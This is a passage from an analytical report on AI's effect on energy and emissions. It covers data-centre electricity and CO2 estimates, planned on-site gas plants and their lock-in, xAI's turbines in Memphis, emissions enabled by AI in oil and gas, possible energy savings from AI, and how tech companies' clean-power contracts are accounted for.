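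How much an efficiency gain increases AI use also depends on which costs it reduces. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt drawn all year costs about $700. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year over five years. A better cooling system therefore hardly changes the price of an answer and is unlikely to increase use much. Software that needs a tenth of the computing for the same answer saves on chips as well as electricity, so it can cut the price enough to attract many more users.

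Ordinary chat could not account for the planned growth in data-centre electricity use. Ten billion answers a day, about as many as the world's internet searches, would take 3.65 TWh a year at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, which is less than 1% of what data centres use. Kauf (2026), in the IEA presentation *Powering the Digital Economy*, estimates that the electricity data centres use today could produce more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. She concludes that the forecast growth "rests on the rise of new modes" such as agents. An agent can work unattended for hours, so human attention no longer limits how much computing people can use. AI companies have not published how they expect to divide their new capacity among agents, video, training and other work, so every forecast lacks this important information.

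The IEA's high-efficiency case gives some idea of how much efficiency could save without further rebound. It assumes smaller models and better software and hardware than the central case, but the same demand for AI and other digital services. Data centres then use 868 TWh in 2030, only 8% less than in the central case and 79% more than in 2025.

Even that saving may not materialise while AI chips are scarce, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least late 2027. As long as companies can sell all the computing their chips provide, they have little reason to buy fewer chips or switch any off when a model becomes more efficient. They can serve more customers with the same chips instead, so electricity use depends mainly on how many chips the factories ship. Efficiency could start to reduce total electricity use once chip supply catches up and companies can provide more computing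 than they can sell.

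## Emissions from the plants that power data centres

In *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, Gianluca Guidi, Francesca Dominici and colleagues at Harvard attributed an estimated 25.7 million metric tonnes of CO2 to 403 of the largest US data centres over the year to April 2025. Press reports such as WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) also give 28.3 million tons, which is the same quantity in US short tons (907 kg each).

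Developers have since announced gas-fired power plants at data centres to supply them directly. Together, these on-site plants could emit more than ten times as much, but most are still only planned.

### Emissions so far

The Harvard team took its list of sites from a commercial database and used satellite images to measure the buildings, according to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers* (2026). The researchers estimated each site's electricity use from its size and operating hours. They then used US Environmental Protection Agency data to identify which fuels supplied the utilities that serve it. The sites used 82 TWh, of which gas supplied 38%, coal 15%, nuclear 21%, and hydropower, wind, solar and other renewables about a quarter.

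That mix averages 314 grams of CO2 per kWh, a little below the US average of 348, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). More than half of the electricity went to sites in Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa. Oregon has a lot of hydropower and Iowa a lot of wind, which probably helps explain the lower figure.

The study's estimates range from 68 to 99 TWh and from 21 to 31 million tonnes, depending on how hard the sites are assumed to run. It doesn't cover every very large data centre, and the researchers couldn't separate AI from other computing. Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) modelled AI servers alone in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, and estimated that installing them across the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes a year.

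Dominici told the Associated Press that the Harvard estimate was two to three times what earlier studies had shown. The earlier figures describe 2018, when the largest sites used about 23 TWh, so most of the difference comes from growth since then and isn't evidence that the earlier studies were wrong.

The Harvard sites account for less than half of the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate for all US data centres in 2024. At 314 grams per kWh, generating all 192 TWh would have emitted about 60 million tonnes. That is 4% of the 1,485 million tonnes that the US power industry emitted in 2025.

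All of this is average accounting, which can mislead in a place with as much hydropower as Oregon, as in the small grid described earlier. National figures for 2025 give some idea of which plants supplied the extra electricity. US power-sector emissions rose by 4% and coal generation by 13%, partly because of large data centres, according to government statistics in Spotlight PA (2026). But Energy Connects' *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* notes that gas prices also rose that year. Higher gas prices lead utilities to burn more coal even when demand stays flat, so data centres did not cause the whole increase.

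On the IEA's figures, US data centres used about 40 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. Generating all of it in efficient gas plants, at the 389 grams per kWh used earlier, would have added about 16 million tonnes of emissions, while generating it in coal plants, at roughly 1,000 grams, would have added about 40 million. The power sector's total emissions rose by about 57 million tonnes.

The IEA expects global data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of all power-generation emissions that year. That implies about 175 million tonnes now, or roughly 360 grams per kWh. In the IEA's central case, data centres' electricity use grows almost two and a half times over the same period, so the projection relies on their power getting cleaner, to about 290 grams per kWh. At today's rate, the same electricity use would emit about 430 million tonnes.

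The insurer Allianz Trade, cited in GMA News' *Data centers emitting more CO2 than thought*, puts 2025 emissions far higher, at 286 million tons. Dividing that by the IEA's 485 TWh gives 590 grams per kWh, compared with a world average of 435. Data centres are unlikely to run on power that much dirtier than average, given how many are in the United States and Europe. Allianz Trade probably counts more electricity than the IEA does, or includes emissions from sources other than power generation. Company reports aren't a good check on either estimate, because totals like the 171 million tons in Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* include everything six companies emit, not just emissions from their data centres.

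### Estimates for planned on-site gas

The largest project is in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is developing a data centre for OpenAI. The plans include 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, according to Latitude Media's *The problem with the US gas bonanza for data centers*. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the watchdog group Environmental Integrity Project, estimates that the plant would emit up to 48 million tonnes a year. Even at 60% of full output, it would emit 29 million tonnes, more than the 403 data centres in the Harvard team's study combined.

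Several groups have added up such projects. WIRED reviewed air permits for gas plants at 11 campuses linked to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and found that they could emit more than 129 million tons a year, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations* (2026). Bird and colleagues counted 74 plants, and Day and Chediak (2026) analysed 99 for Bloomberg News in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), from the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted capacity but did not estimate emissions.

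| Estimate (all 2026) | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Emissions (million tonnes a year) | Assumed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, April | 11 campuses | | 129 (117 if short tons) | Permitted maximum |
| Bird and colleagues, June | 74 plants | 143 | 600 | 100% |
| Day and Chediak, August | 99 plants | 126 | 318 | 60% |
| Martos, August | All in development | 189 | | |
| BloombergNEF, November | All announced | | 345 | |

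*Data Center Emissions* (Nelder, 2026) compares the Environmental Integrity Project's published total of 662 million short tons with the power industry's total in metric tonnes, and gets 45% of US power emissions. In matching units, the share is 40%. Nelder also scales Day and Chediak's estimate up to Martos's 189 gigawatts and reports 447 million tonnes, but his method gives 477 million.

Bird's total is nearly twice Day and Chediak's, but dividing each total by the electricity behind it gives about 480 grams per kWh in both cases. If Day and Chediak's 126 gigawatts ran at full output all year, they would emit about 530 million tonnes, and scaling that up to 143 gigawatts gives 600 million. Nearly all the difference between the totals therefore comes from different assumptions about how many hours the plants will run.

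Air permits, which limit what a plant may emit, usually assume that the plant runs at full output. That overstates the likely output of a plant that serves one data centre. An operator without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden swings in load, and the IEA finds that reliable on-site supply takes 30% to 70% more capacity than demand. A plant with that much spare capacity can average no more than 59% to 77% of its full output. At those rates, Bird's 143 gigawatts would emit roughly 350 to 460 million tonnes.

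None of these totals includes methane that leaks from the wells and pipelines supplying the plants, so the full effect on the climate would be larger.

### Why BloombergNEF gives both 345 million tonnes and 10%

BloombergNEF estimates that on-site plants would emit 345 million tonnes a year if developers built every one they have announced. It says this would raise emissions by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. But 345 million tonnes is 23% of that total, which was 1,485 million tonnes.

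The likeliest explanation is that the 10% is a net figure, which subtracts what the data centres would have caused by taking power from the grid. The arithmetic fits if most of the plants use simple-cycle turbines, which burn gas and throw away the heat in the exhaust. Bird and colleagues' figure for these is equivalent to about 600 grams per kWh. At that rate, 345 million tonnes corresponds to 575 TWh. The same electricity from the grid, at the US average of 348 grams, would emit 200 million tonnes. The difference is 145 million, or 9.8% of the power sector's emissions. (At Day and Chediak's 480 grams, the difference would be only about 6%.)

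The net figure is the relevant one for a ban on on-site gas, because the data centres might connect to the grid instead, while the gross figure is relevant for a moratorium on data centres, because without them neither supply would be needed. Both comparisons are approximate. The net figure uses average grid emissions, but where coal plants would meet the extra demand, moving a data centre from its own gas plant to the grid could raise emissions.

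### How much of it developers will build

Hardly anyone expects every announced plant to go ahead. If they all did, US on-site gas alone would emit about as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2035. Martos told Axios (*A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming*, 2026) that it is "nearly impossible nowadays to guess" which proposals are serious. According to Global Energy Monitor (2026), more than half of the gas projects tied to data centres have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year.

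At the end of April 2026, developers had not applied for air permits for projects that make up 58% of the emissions in Bird's total. Projects with final permits made up 20%, or about 120 million tonnes at full output, and only four were under construction.

Even a permit is weak evidence that a plant will run. Fermi America, which former Texas governor Rick Perry co-founded, has a permit for 90 turbines near Amarillo with a combined capacity of 6 gigawatts. By spring it had started building, but it had announced no major customer for its data centre, its shares had fallen by 81% since October, and its chief executive and finance chief had resigned.

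Techstrong.it's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) counts about 90 gigawatts of announced on-site generation, of which about 2 gigawatts are operating. The IEA tracked US projects by satellite and finds that about a fifth have started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

These capacities can be turned into emissions:

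**emissions = capacity × 8,760 hours × load × carbon intensity**

Running at full output, 126 gigawatts of capacity would generate 1,104 TWh a year. At 70% load, it would generate 773 TWh and emit 317 million tonnes, assuming 410 grams per kWh. The table applies the same 70% load to other capacities. Because 410 grams is close to what an efficient plant achieves, the table also shows the result for less efficient simple-cycle turbines.

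| On-site gas in use | Emissions at 410 g/kWh | Emissions at 600 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW (operating in August 2026) | 5 million tonnes | 7 million tonnes |
| 15 GW (IEA low figure for 2030) | 38 million tonnes | 55 million tonnes |
| 27 GW (IEA high figure for 2030) | 68 million tonnes | 99 million tonnes |
| 126 GW (all 99 plants) | 317 million tonnes | 464 million tonnes |

The load and the carbon intensities are assumptions. The 317 million figure almost matches Day and Chediak's total only because a higher load and cleaner plants happen to cancel out. The capacity matters much more. If the IEA is right, on-site gas will emit about an eighth to a fifth of what the full list of projects implies. That would still exceed the Harvard team's total for the country's largest data centres.

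### Why developers choose gas

Developers build their own plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take years even after a data centre has planning approval. Requests to join the Texas grid alone had reached 474 gigawatts by August 2026. A plant that supplies only its own data centre needs no approval from the utility or the grid operator. David Pomerantz, who runs the utility watchdog Energy and Policy Institute, told Bloomberg that companies under this pressure are "sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty".

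Data centre owners are in a hurry to get power because they lose far more money by leaving chips idle than by paying double for electricity. On the figures given earlier, the equipment in an AI data centre costs more than ten times as much per year as the electricity it uses.

Wind and solar have so far played a very small part. BloombergNEF attributes this to the land they need and the difficulty of increasing their output on demand. Bird and colleagues think developers should use them anyway, with batteries. Amazon is considering solar and storage for its 7.65-gigawatt gas site in Pecos County, Texas.

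Public policy has helped gas too. In March 2026, President Trump asked technology companies to build their own power plants or otherwise cover the cost of their electricity, so that households would not pay for it. Texas offers grants and loans to new gas plants, including those that sell up to half their power to a data centre. Ohio's sales-tax exemption for data centres can also cover their generators.

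The same hurry leads developers to build dirtier plants. A combined-cycle plant uses its exhaust heat to make steam and drive another turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas. Bird's emissions figures convert to about 390 grams per kWh for combined-cycle plants, 445 for engines and 600 for simple-cycle turbines. All three emit more per kWh than the average US grid. Many developers would prefer combined-cycle plants but can't get the turbines for years. Engines and simple-cycle turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centres, compared with 17% for other gas projects worldwide, according to Global Energy Monitor data from the American Public Power Association.

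Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that building an on-site gas plant will remain faster than waiting for a grid connection. It says most data centre operators would prefer to connect to the grid.

### Lock-in

Many developers describe their gas plants as temporary, for use only until they are connected to the grid. BloombergNEF warns that the plants may keep running afterwards because running them will be profitable. This is called lock-in, and it happens because closing a plant doesn't recover the money already spent on it.

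A simple-cycle plant needs 10,688 British thermal units (Btu) of gas to generate a kilowatt-hour, so at an illustrative price of $4 per million Btu, its fuel costs 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If building the plant adds another 3 cents and clean power from the grid costs 6 cents, the grid is cheaper before construction, because gas power costs 7.3 cents in total. Once the plant exists, switching it off saves the owner only the 4.3 cents of fuel, and replacement power costs 6 cents, so the plant keeps running. The incentive to keep running is stronger for a combined-cycle plant, whose fuel would cost about 3 cents.

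A gigawatt of gas generation running at 70% load and 410 grams per kWh emits about 2.5 million tonnes a year. Its total emissions are 13 million tonnes if it closes after five years and 75 million if it runs for thirty.

Lock-in can be avoided. In the simple-cycle example, a carbon price of about $28 a tonne would make the clean grid power cheaper than running the plant. An owner with a grid connection might also keep the turbines as backup and run them only a few hundred hours a year. Some developers plan to sell surplus electricity to the grid, where it could displace coal, wind or solar power. But these outcomes all depend on later prices and rules, while a permit usually allows the plant to run from the start. Martos, quoted by EUCI, says the projects that do get built are "locking in emissions".

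Comparing a new gas plant with the coal plant it replaces can also hide an increase in emissions. In Homer City, Pennsylvania, a developer is replacing a demolished coal plant with a 4.7-gigawatt gas plant, mostly to power a data centre. Bird and colleagues report the developer's claim that the new plant will emit about half as much as the old one. That can be true only per unit of electricity. The coal plant emitted about 1.2 million tonnes in 2023, the year it closed, whereas the gas plant could emit 16 million a year.

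### Local air pollution and xAI's turbines in Memphis

A tonne of CO2 warms the climate equally wherever a plant emits it, but other pollutants do most of their harm nearby. Nitrogen oxides from gas turbines help form smog, and fine particles can trigger asthma and heart attacks. Bird's 74 plants could emit about 40,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 30,000 tonnes of fine particles a year. Like the CO2 total, these amounts assume full output.

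Many of the sites are remote. About 560,000 people live within three miles of the 67 plants with known locations, and six have no neighbours within that distance. For a 1.6-gigawatt plant planned in Tucker County, West Virginia, researchers commissioned by local opponents projected one or two extra deaths a year. The risk is greater when the turbines are in a city.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought in gas turbines to help power its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because it wanted more power than local suppliers could provide. It had obtained approval to draw 150 megawatts from the grid, and later another 150. The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced the data centre in June 2024, and xAI says it launched the facility in 122 days. The site is in Boxtown, a South Memphis neighbourhood founded by formerly enslaved people, which already had an oil refinery and a steel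 mill nearby.

Aerial surveys by the Southern Environmental Law Center and SouthWings, a volunteer pilots' group, found 35 turbines at xAI's site, and thermal images showed at least 33 of them running. The law centre gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. xAI then removed all but 15 turbines, and the county health department granted a permit for those.

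In late 2025 the company opened a second data centre just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In February 2026 the NAACP's lawyers gave notice of another suit, alleging that xAI had installed 27 turbines there without a permit. Hundreds of residents testified about noise and pollution at a hearing that month. On 11 March the state gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines.

At full output, the Southaven plant would emit about 5.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, almost 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of the emissions from training Grok 4. People living as close as half a mile away would breathe its exhaust. Regulators could have prevented much of the harm without restricting AI in general, by requiring permits and pollution controls before the turbines started. xAI would then have had to open later or with less computing power.

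## Models of AI's effect on emissions elsewhere

The world's energy use emitted about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2024, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen. A 1% change in that total would be 380 million tonnes, roughly twice what data centres emit now. AI could lower or raise that total, because it can help grid operators use more wind power and also help oil companies find more oil. Researchers' estimates of AI's effect in 2035 range from a cut of 5.4 billion tonnes a year to an increase of 1.8 billion, largely because they count different uses of AI.

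### Savings in power, food and transport

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2035 AI could cut emissions in three sectors by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. That is 12% to 20% of the 27.2 billion tonnes those sectors emitted in 2023. The researchers work at the Grantham Research Institute in London and at Systemiq, a consulting and investment firm.

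| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Cut in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 20% more electricity from the same solar and wind farms | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier and cheaper substitutes, with 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | More car sharing and more electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

To estimate market shares, they rated each clean product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-step scale from −2 to +2. They combined the ratings into a weighted score, then converted it into a market share using an S-shaped curve based on how earlier technologies spread. They did this for 2035 with and without AI's help and counted the difference as AI's contribution. The curve rises slowly at first and then steeply, so near the middle a slightly better rating for taste can add a lot of market share.

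The result therefore depends on the researchers' judgement of how far AI will improve the taste and price of substitutes for meat and dairy. Their low and high estimates differ by 2.2 billion tonnes, and food accounts for 2.1 billion of that. The high estimate assumes that substitutes become as cheap as every kind of meat and dairy product and win up to half the market in about ten years. AI has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, but much more is needed to produce a cheap burger that people prefer to beef.

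The power estimate depends on the 20% gain. Weather determines most of a solar farm's output, and better forecasting can mainly save power that the grid would otherwise have to reject. Stern and colleagues also mention a 20% gain that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found for wind farms, but that gain was in the power's economic value, which can rise without any extra generation.

The paper compares the cuts with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions from data centres' electricity. The comparison includes the electricity for everything AI does, but counts the effects of only those uses that help the climate. It leaves out rebound effects and AI's use in high-emission industries, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison is reasonable evidence of what AI could do if companies and governments directed it at these problems, but a poor forecast of its actual effect on emissions.

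### Enabled emissions from oil and gas

Enabled emissions come from activities that AI makes more productive. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) gives the example of a 2019 AI partnership between Microsoft and ExxonMobil, which the companies said could raise Exxon's output by up to 50,000 barrels a day. At 0.43 tonnes per barrel, the rate implied by figures in *Counting own goals* (2026), 50,000 barrels a day would emit about 8 million tonnes a year.

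Extra oil from one company lowers the price a little and leads others to pump less, so the world's emissions would rise by less than 8 million tonnes. Estimating the net effect takes a model of the whole economy. Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner, Holly Alpine and Maksym Chepeliev published such an estimate in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. The Alpines left Microsoft in 2024 and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign. Chepeliev is an economist at Purdue University who works on the model they used, according to *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026).

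The general equilibrium model simulates how producers and consumers respond to prices until supply matches demand in every market. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, the team converted data and forecasts of AI's benefits into "productivity shocks", the amounts by which AI raises each industry's productivity. If oil companies can produce a barrel with less labour and equipment, oil gets cheaper and people burn more of it. If wind and solar companies become more productive, their power gets cheaper and displaces some fossil fuel.

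The team ran 64 scenarios, with AI adoption ranging from none to heavy, and aligned the results with the IEA's projections for 2035. When AI helped both kinds of energy, emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year. The team estimates that this is 3.3 to 13.3 times what data centres emit, which implies that they emit about 140 million tonnes. If data centres instead emit the 175 million tonnes derived earlier from the IEA's projection, the ratio would be 2.7 to 10.

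Emissions fell only in scenarios where AI gave fossil fuels no productivity gain, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026). But Inside Climate News reports that emissions would stay flat if AI improved renewables four to five times as much as oil and gas. Both findings can hold only if no scenario with fossil gains gave renewables a lead that large, so the first finding partly reflects which scenarios the modelers chose to run.

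The size of the fossil fuel industry explains much of the result. Fossil fuels supply roughly 80 of every 100 units of the world's energy, and clean sources supply the other 20. If AI raises the output of both by 5%, fossil fuels gain 4 units and clean sources gain 1. Even if the extra clean unit displaces a fossil one, fossil use rises by 3. Clean sources would need a 20% gain to cancel the increase, four times the percentage gain for fossil fuels. This calculation is far cruder than the team's model, but it gives nearly the same break-even point.

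The models' inputs are harder to trust than the mechanism. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes IEA estimates that AI can increase technically recoverable fossil reserves by 5% and cut the cost of deepwater drilling by 10%. An industry analysis cited in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) expects AI and other digital tools to cut production costs by 10% to 20%. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie goes much further, estimating that companies could extract another 470 billion to 1,000 billion barrels from existing fields by 2050. *Counting own goals* converts this to 18 to 38 billion barrels a year and calls the resulting emissions estimates "unrealistic, or even absurd". The lower figure is about half of the world's current annual oil output.

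Oil companies report gains from AI. Boston Consulting Group says AI can process a three-dimensional seismic survey in about two weeks instead of a year. But faster analysis doesn't necessarily produce more oil, and *Counting own goals* concludes that its two company examples don't establish a general causal link between digital technology and fossil fuel output. Schön and colleagues interviewed two experts, who both thought efficiency gains could lead to more extraction. An increase in emissions is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured one.

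The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade group, told Axios that its industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions. That can be true of wells and refineries, where IEA's *AI and climate change* points out that AI helps find methane leaks. But most of oil's emissions come from customers burning it, and cleaner wells and refineries don't reduce those.

Enabled emissions could be dealt with directly by a carbon price or by limits on the contracts behind them, but not by a clean grid or a pause on new data centres. According to an Axios report that Roberts lists, Google dropped future AI projects for oil extraction in 2020, though competitors can take over such work.

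### Energy savings and economic growth

The IEA models energy use across the economy and estimates that wide adoption of existing AI tools could save about 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, equal to 3% of the energy that final users consume today. One exajoule is 278 TWh. Industry would provide 8 EJ of the savings, from software that adjusts production processes and cuts waste.

Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* estimates the corresponding cut in emissions at about 1.4 billion tonnes a year, or 750 million after subtracting the emissions of AI's own infrastructure. The larger figure is less than half of Stern and colleagues' lowest estimate, though the two studies cover different activities.

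The IEA extrapolated the savings from case studies, and its total depends mainly on the assumption that companies everywhere will copy the successful cases. He et al. cite savings of 8% to 40% from AI building management and 10% to 40% in industrial pilots. Applying such wide ranges to a whole sector leaves a lot of room for error, and companies probably try AI first where they expect it to work best. The IEA's estimate also leaves out any rebound effect.

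AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA started from models by the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, in which AI makes world GDP 1.3% to 3.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Energy demand then rises by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ. Each extra 1% of GDP adds only about 0.7% to energy demand, because much of the growth occurs in office-based services and in rich countries. The IEA's summary of the same work, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives the increase as 1% to 4%. That range may be a share of final consumption, since 6 to 19 EJ is 1.3% to 4.2% of today's 450 EJ.

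| Effect on world energy use in 2035 | EJ |
|---|---|
| Data centres, central case (1,193 TWh) | +4.3 |
| Faster economic growth | +6 to +19 |
| AI tools that save energy, if widely adopted | −13.5 |

The IEA warns against adding these estimates together, because the data-centre forecast rests on much better evidence than the other two. The estimates also don't all measure energy in the same way. A rough sum still shows how much the result depends on the growth effect. If the growth effect is at its smallest, companies would have to achieve about three-quarters of the possible savings before AI reduced energy use. If it is at its largest, AI would add nearly 10 EJ even if they achieved all the savings.

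Other models allow for much more economic growth. MIT Sloan (2026) projects that a 25% boost to world output would raise expected warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. It reports that the direct emissions of AI and data centres add only about 0.1°C. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and concludes that AI makes climate change worse.

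These results are a weak reason to oppose AI in particular, since anything else that made the world richer would also increase energy use. They do make clean energy more urgent. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology have a much larger effect on future demand than an AI-driven boost to growth.

### How quickly energy companies adopt AI

Most successes with AI in the energy sector so far have been individual case studies, according to the IEA. Energy companies in its 2025 survey named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. From 2018 to 2024, AI specialists' share of the workforce was on average 40% smaller in utilities, oil, gas and mining than in industries such as finance and education.

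Many companies also lack the data and equipment that AI needs. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10% to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters. Regulators in many places also let utilities earn a set return on capital spending, so utilities profit from building a new power line but may not profit from software that makes the line unnecessary. This gives them little financial reason to pursue the 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity that the IEA estimates AI could free up, which is more than the installed capacity of all data centres.

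Investors haven't put much money into the idea either. Only 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies whose main selling point is AI.

Oil and gas companies may be adopting AI faster than renewable energy companies. Axios reports that oil and gas companies have adopted AI more quickly over the past two years, while DIGIT describes most renewable energy projects as still in the pilot or research phase. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* cites an estimate that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas in 2022 as in renewables and nuclear power. None of these sources measures how much AI each industry uses, and the IEA's staffing figures group oil and gas with utilities. If oil companies are ahead, emissions could rise in the next few years even if renewable companies eventually gain more from AI.

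The delay matters because CO2 stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and a tonne saved in 2040 doesn't undo the warming that a tonne emitted today causes in the meantime. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, account for such delays when they weigh AI's emissions against its benefits.

### Specialised models and frontier models

Most of these savings don't depend on frontier models. The IEA says many commercial AI products in the energy sector, such as software that predicts a building's heating needs from past data, still use older methods. Newer tools for weather forecasting or factory control often use neural networks, but usually small ones trained on data for a single task. These networks typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than a frontier model.

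Stern and colleagues' examples are also specialised systems, including a program that predicts protein structures, thermostats that learn a household's habits, and cameras that track food waste in kitchens. Google's much-cited 40% cut in the energy it uses for cooling data centres came from a DeepMind system of this kind. A study by He and colleagues relies mainly on direct measurements in buildings and industry, and uses language models' effect on the speed of office work only as a loose upper limit on energy savings.

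None of the three models divides its result between language models and specialised AI, so frontier AI's exact share of the savings is unknown. On present evidence, it is probably small. A government could therefore restrict frontier AI and keep most of the tools behind the IEA's estimate. Citing those tools to excuse the emissions of a new frontier data centre credits it with savings that mostly come from other software.

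The same reasoning applies to enabled emissions. In 2006, Nvidia released software that let programmers use its chips for general computing, and oil companies were soon using the chips to analyse geological surveys. Much of the industry's AI still does specialised work of this kind, and restricting chatbots would not stop it. But oil companies are starting to use frontier models too. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, has signed a deal to deploy OpenAI's agents, according to a report that Roberts lists.

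Frontier models could also become more useful for cutting emissions. Researchers and grid operators increasingly use them to work with large amounts of data and text, and specialised models have borrowed designs from them, including one that improved predictions of how new materials will behave. The largest benefit might come from a breakthrough in fusion or long-duration storage, which Alpine and colleagues don't try to estimate in their model. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised them, told Axios that "there is a lot of AI dreaming out there" and that he didn't know how anyone could anticipate and model such advances.

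## Whether new demand has brought clean power

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together hold contracts for about 146 gigawatts of clean power. If all of it ran at an average of 30% of full output, it would generate about 380 TWh a year, more than three-quarters of what the world's data centres used in 2025. But much of it isn't running yet, developers would have built some of it anyway, and all four companies' emissions are rising by double-digit percentages. Demand from data centres is funding clean plants, but so far too few to keep up with its growth.

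### What a contract pays for

The contract a developer can borrow against is usually a power purchase agreement, in which a company promises to buy a plant's electricity at an agreed price, often for 10 to 20 years. The power usually flows into the public grid, and the company receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour, which lets it count that electricity as its own.

A company can also buy certificates alone, from plants that have been running for years. These are cheap and give developers little reason to build another plant. Microsoft relied on them until February 2025. When it stopped, its emissions from purchased electricity, counted by contract, rose from 0.26 million tonnes to 2.71 million in a year, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Counted by location, they rose by only 21%. Most of the tenfold increase therefore came from losing the certificates,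 which had made the company's earlier emissions look lower than they were. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) says the change will bring "more long-term sustainability benefits".

Claims to run on 100% renewable electricity need similar care. Microsoft makes one for the same year, but its contracts covered only 93% of the electricity it used (34.5 of 37.0 TWh). It reaches 100% by also counting the renewable power already in the grids it draws from. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, describes the same practice, as does Amazon's published formula. A new data centre's renewable share can therefore include power from a hydroelectric dam that has supplied the region since the 1960s.

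Even a long contract for a new solar farm may not add clean power to the grid, because the farm might have been built anyway. Xu, Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton modelled this in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (2024). When companies bought enough clean power to equal their yearly use, emissions from the power system changed little or not at all in the long run, because the plants they paid for largely took the place of similar ones that would have been profitable anyway. This result comes from a model and depends on how easily other buyers could have financed those plants, but it still puts the burden of proof on companies that claim their purchases cancel their emissions.

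Additionality is easier to judge for nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its owner had closed it in 2019 because it was unprofitable and now aims to restart it in 2027. Without such a buyer, the reactor would very probably have stayed shut. By contrast, Amazon's contract for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant, also in Pennsylvania, covers power from reactors that were already running and supplying other customers. Meta's 2025 agreement with the Clinton plant in Illinois falls somewhere between the two because the reactor was running, but a state subsidy that kept it open was about to expire. In January 2026 Meta announced further deals to extend the lives of nuclear plants and support new reactor designs.

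The new reactors won't deliver power until about 2030 at the earliest, and most are due later. Geothermal power has arrived sooner, but on a tiny scale. A pilot plant that the start-up Fervo built in Nevada with Google's backing has supplied about 3.5 megawatts since 2023, and a later agreement covers 115 megawatts. Paying extra for the first plants of a new type may do more for the climate than buying another solar farm if the technology then gets cheaper for everyone, which is still uncertain.

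### Annual and hourly matching

Under the usual accounting rules, a company can match its electricity use with clean power over a whole year. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts around the clock, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner buys all the power from a solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours each day, which is also 2,400 megawatt-hours. The owner can then report 100% solar power and no emissions.

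While the sun shines, the data centre uses 800 megawatt-hours and the other 1,600 go to the grid. Over the other sixteen hours, it draws 1,600 megawatt-hours from gas plants. Generating that power emits 622 tonnes a day, at the 389 grams per kWh used earlier for an efficient gas plant. Hourly matching lets the owner count clean power only in the hour the data centre uses it, so the owner would report 33% solar power and 622 tonnes of emissions.

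The effect on the atmosphere depends on what the solar farm changes elsewhere. The table's figures are calculated as if gas plants meet any extra demand at every hour.

| What happens to the solar power | Reported, annual matching | Reported, hourly matching | Actual change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm is additional and its surplus displaces gas | 0 t | 622 t | 0 t |
| The farm is additional, but the grid has no use for half the surplus | 0 t | 622 t | +311 t |
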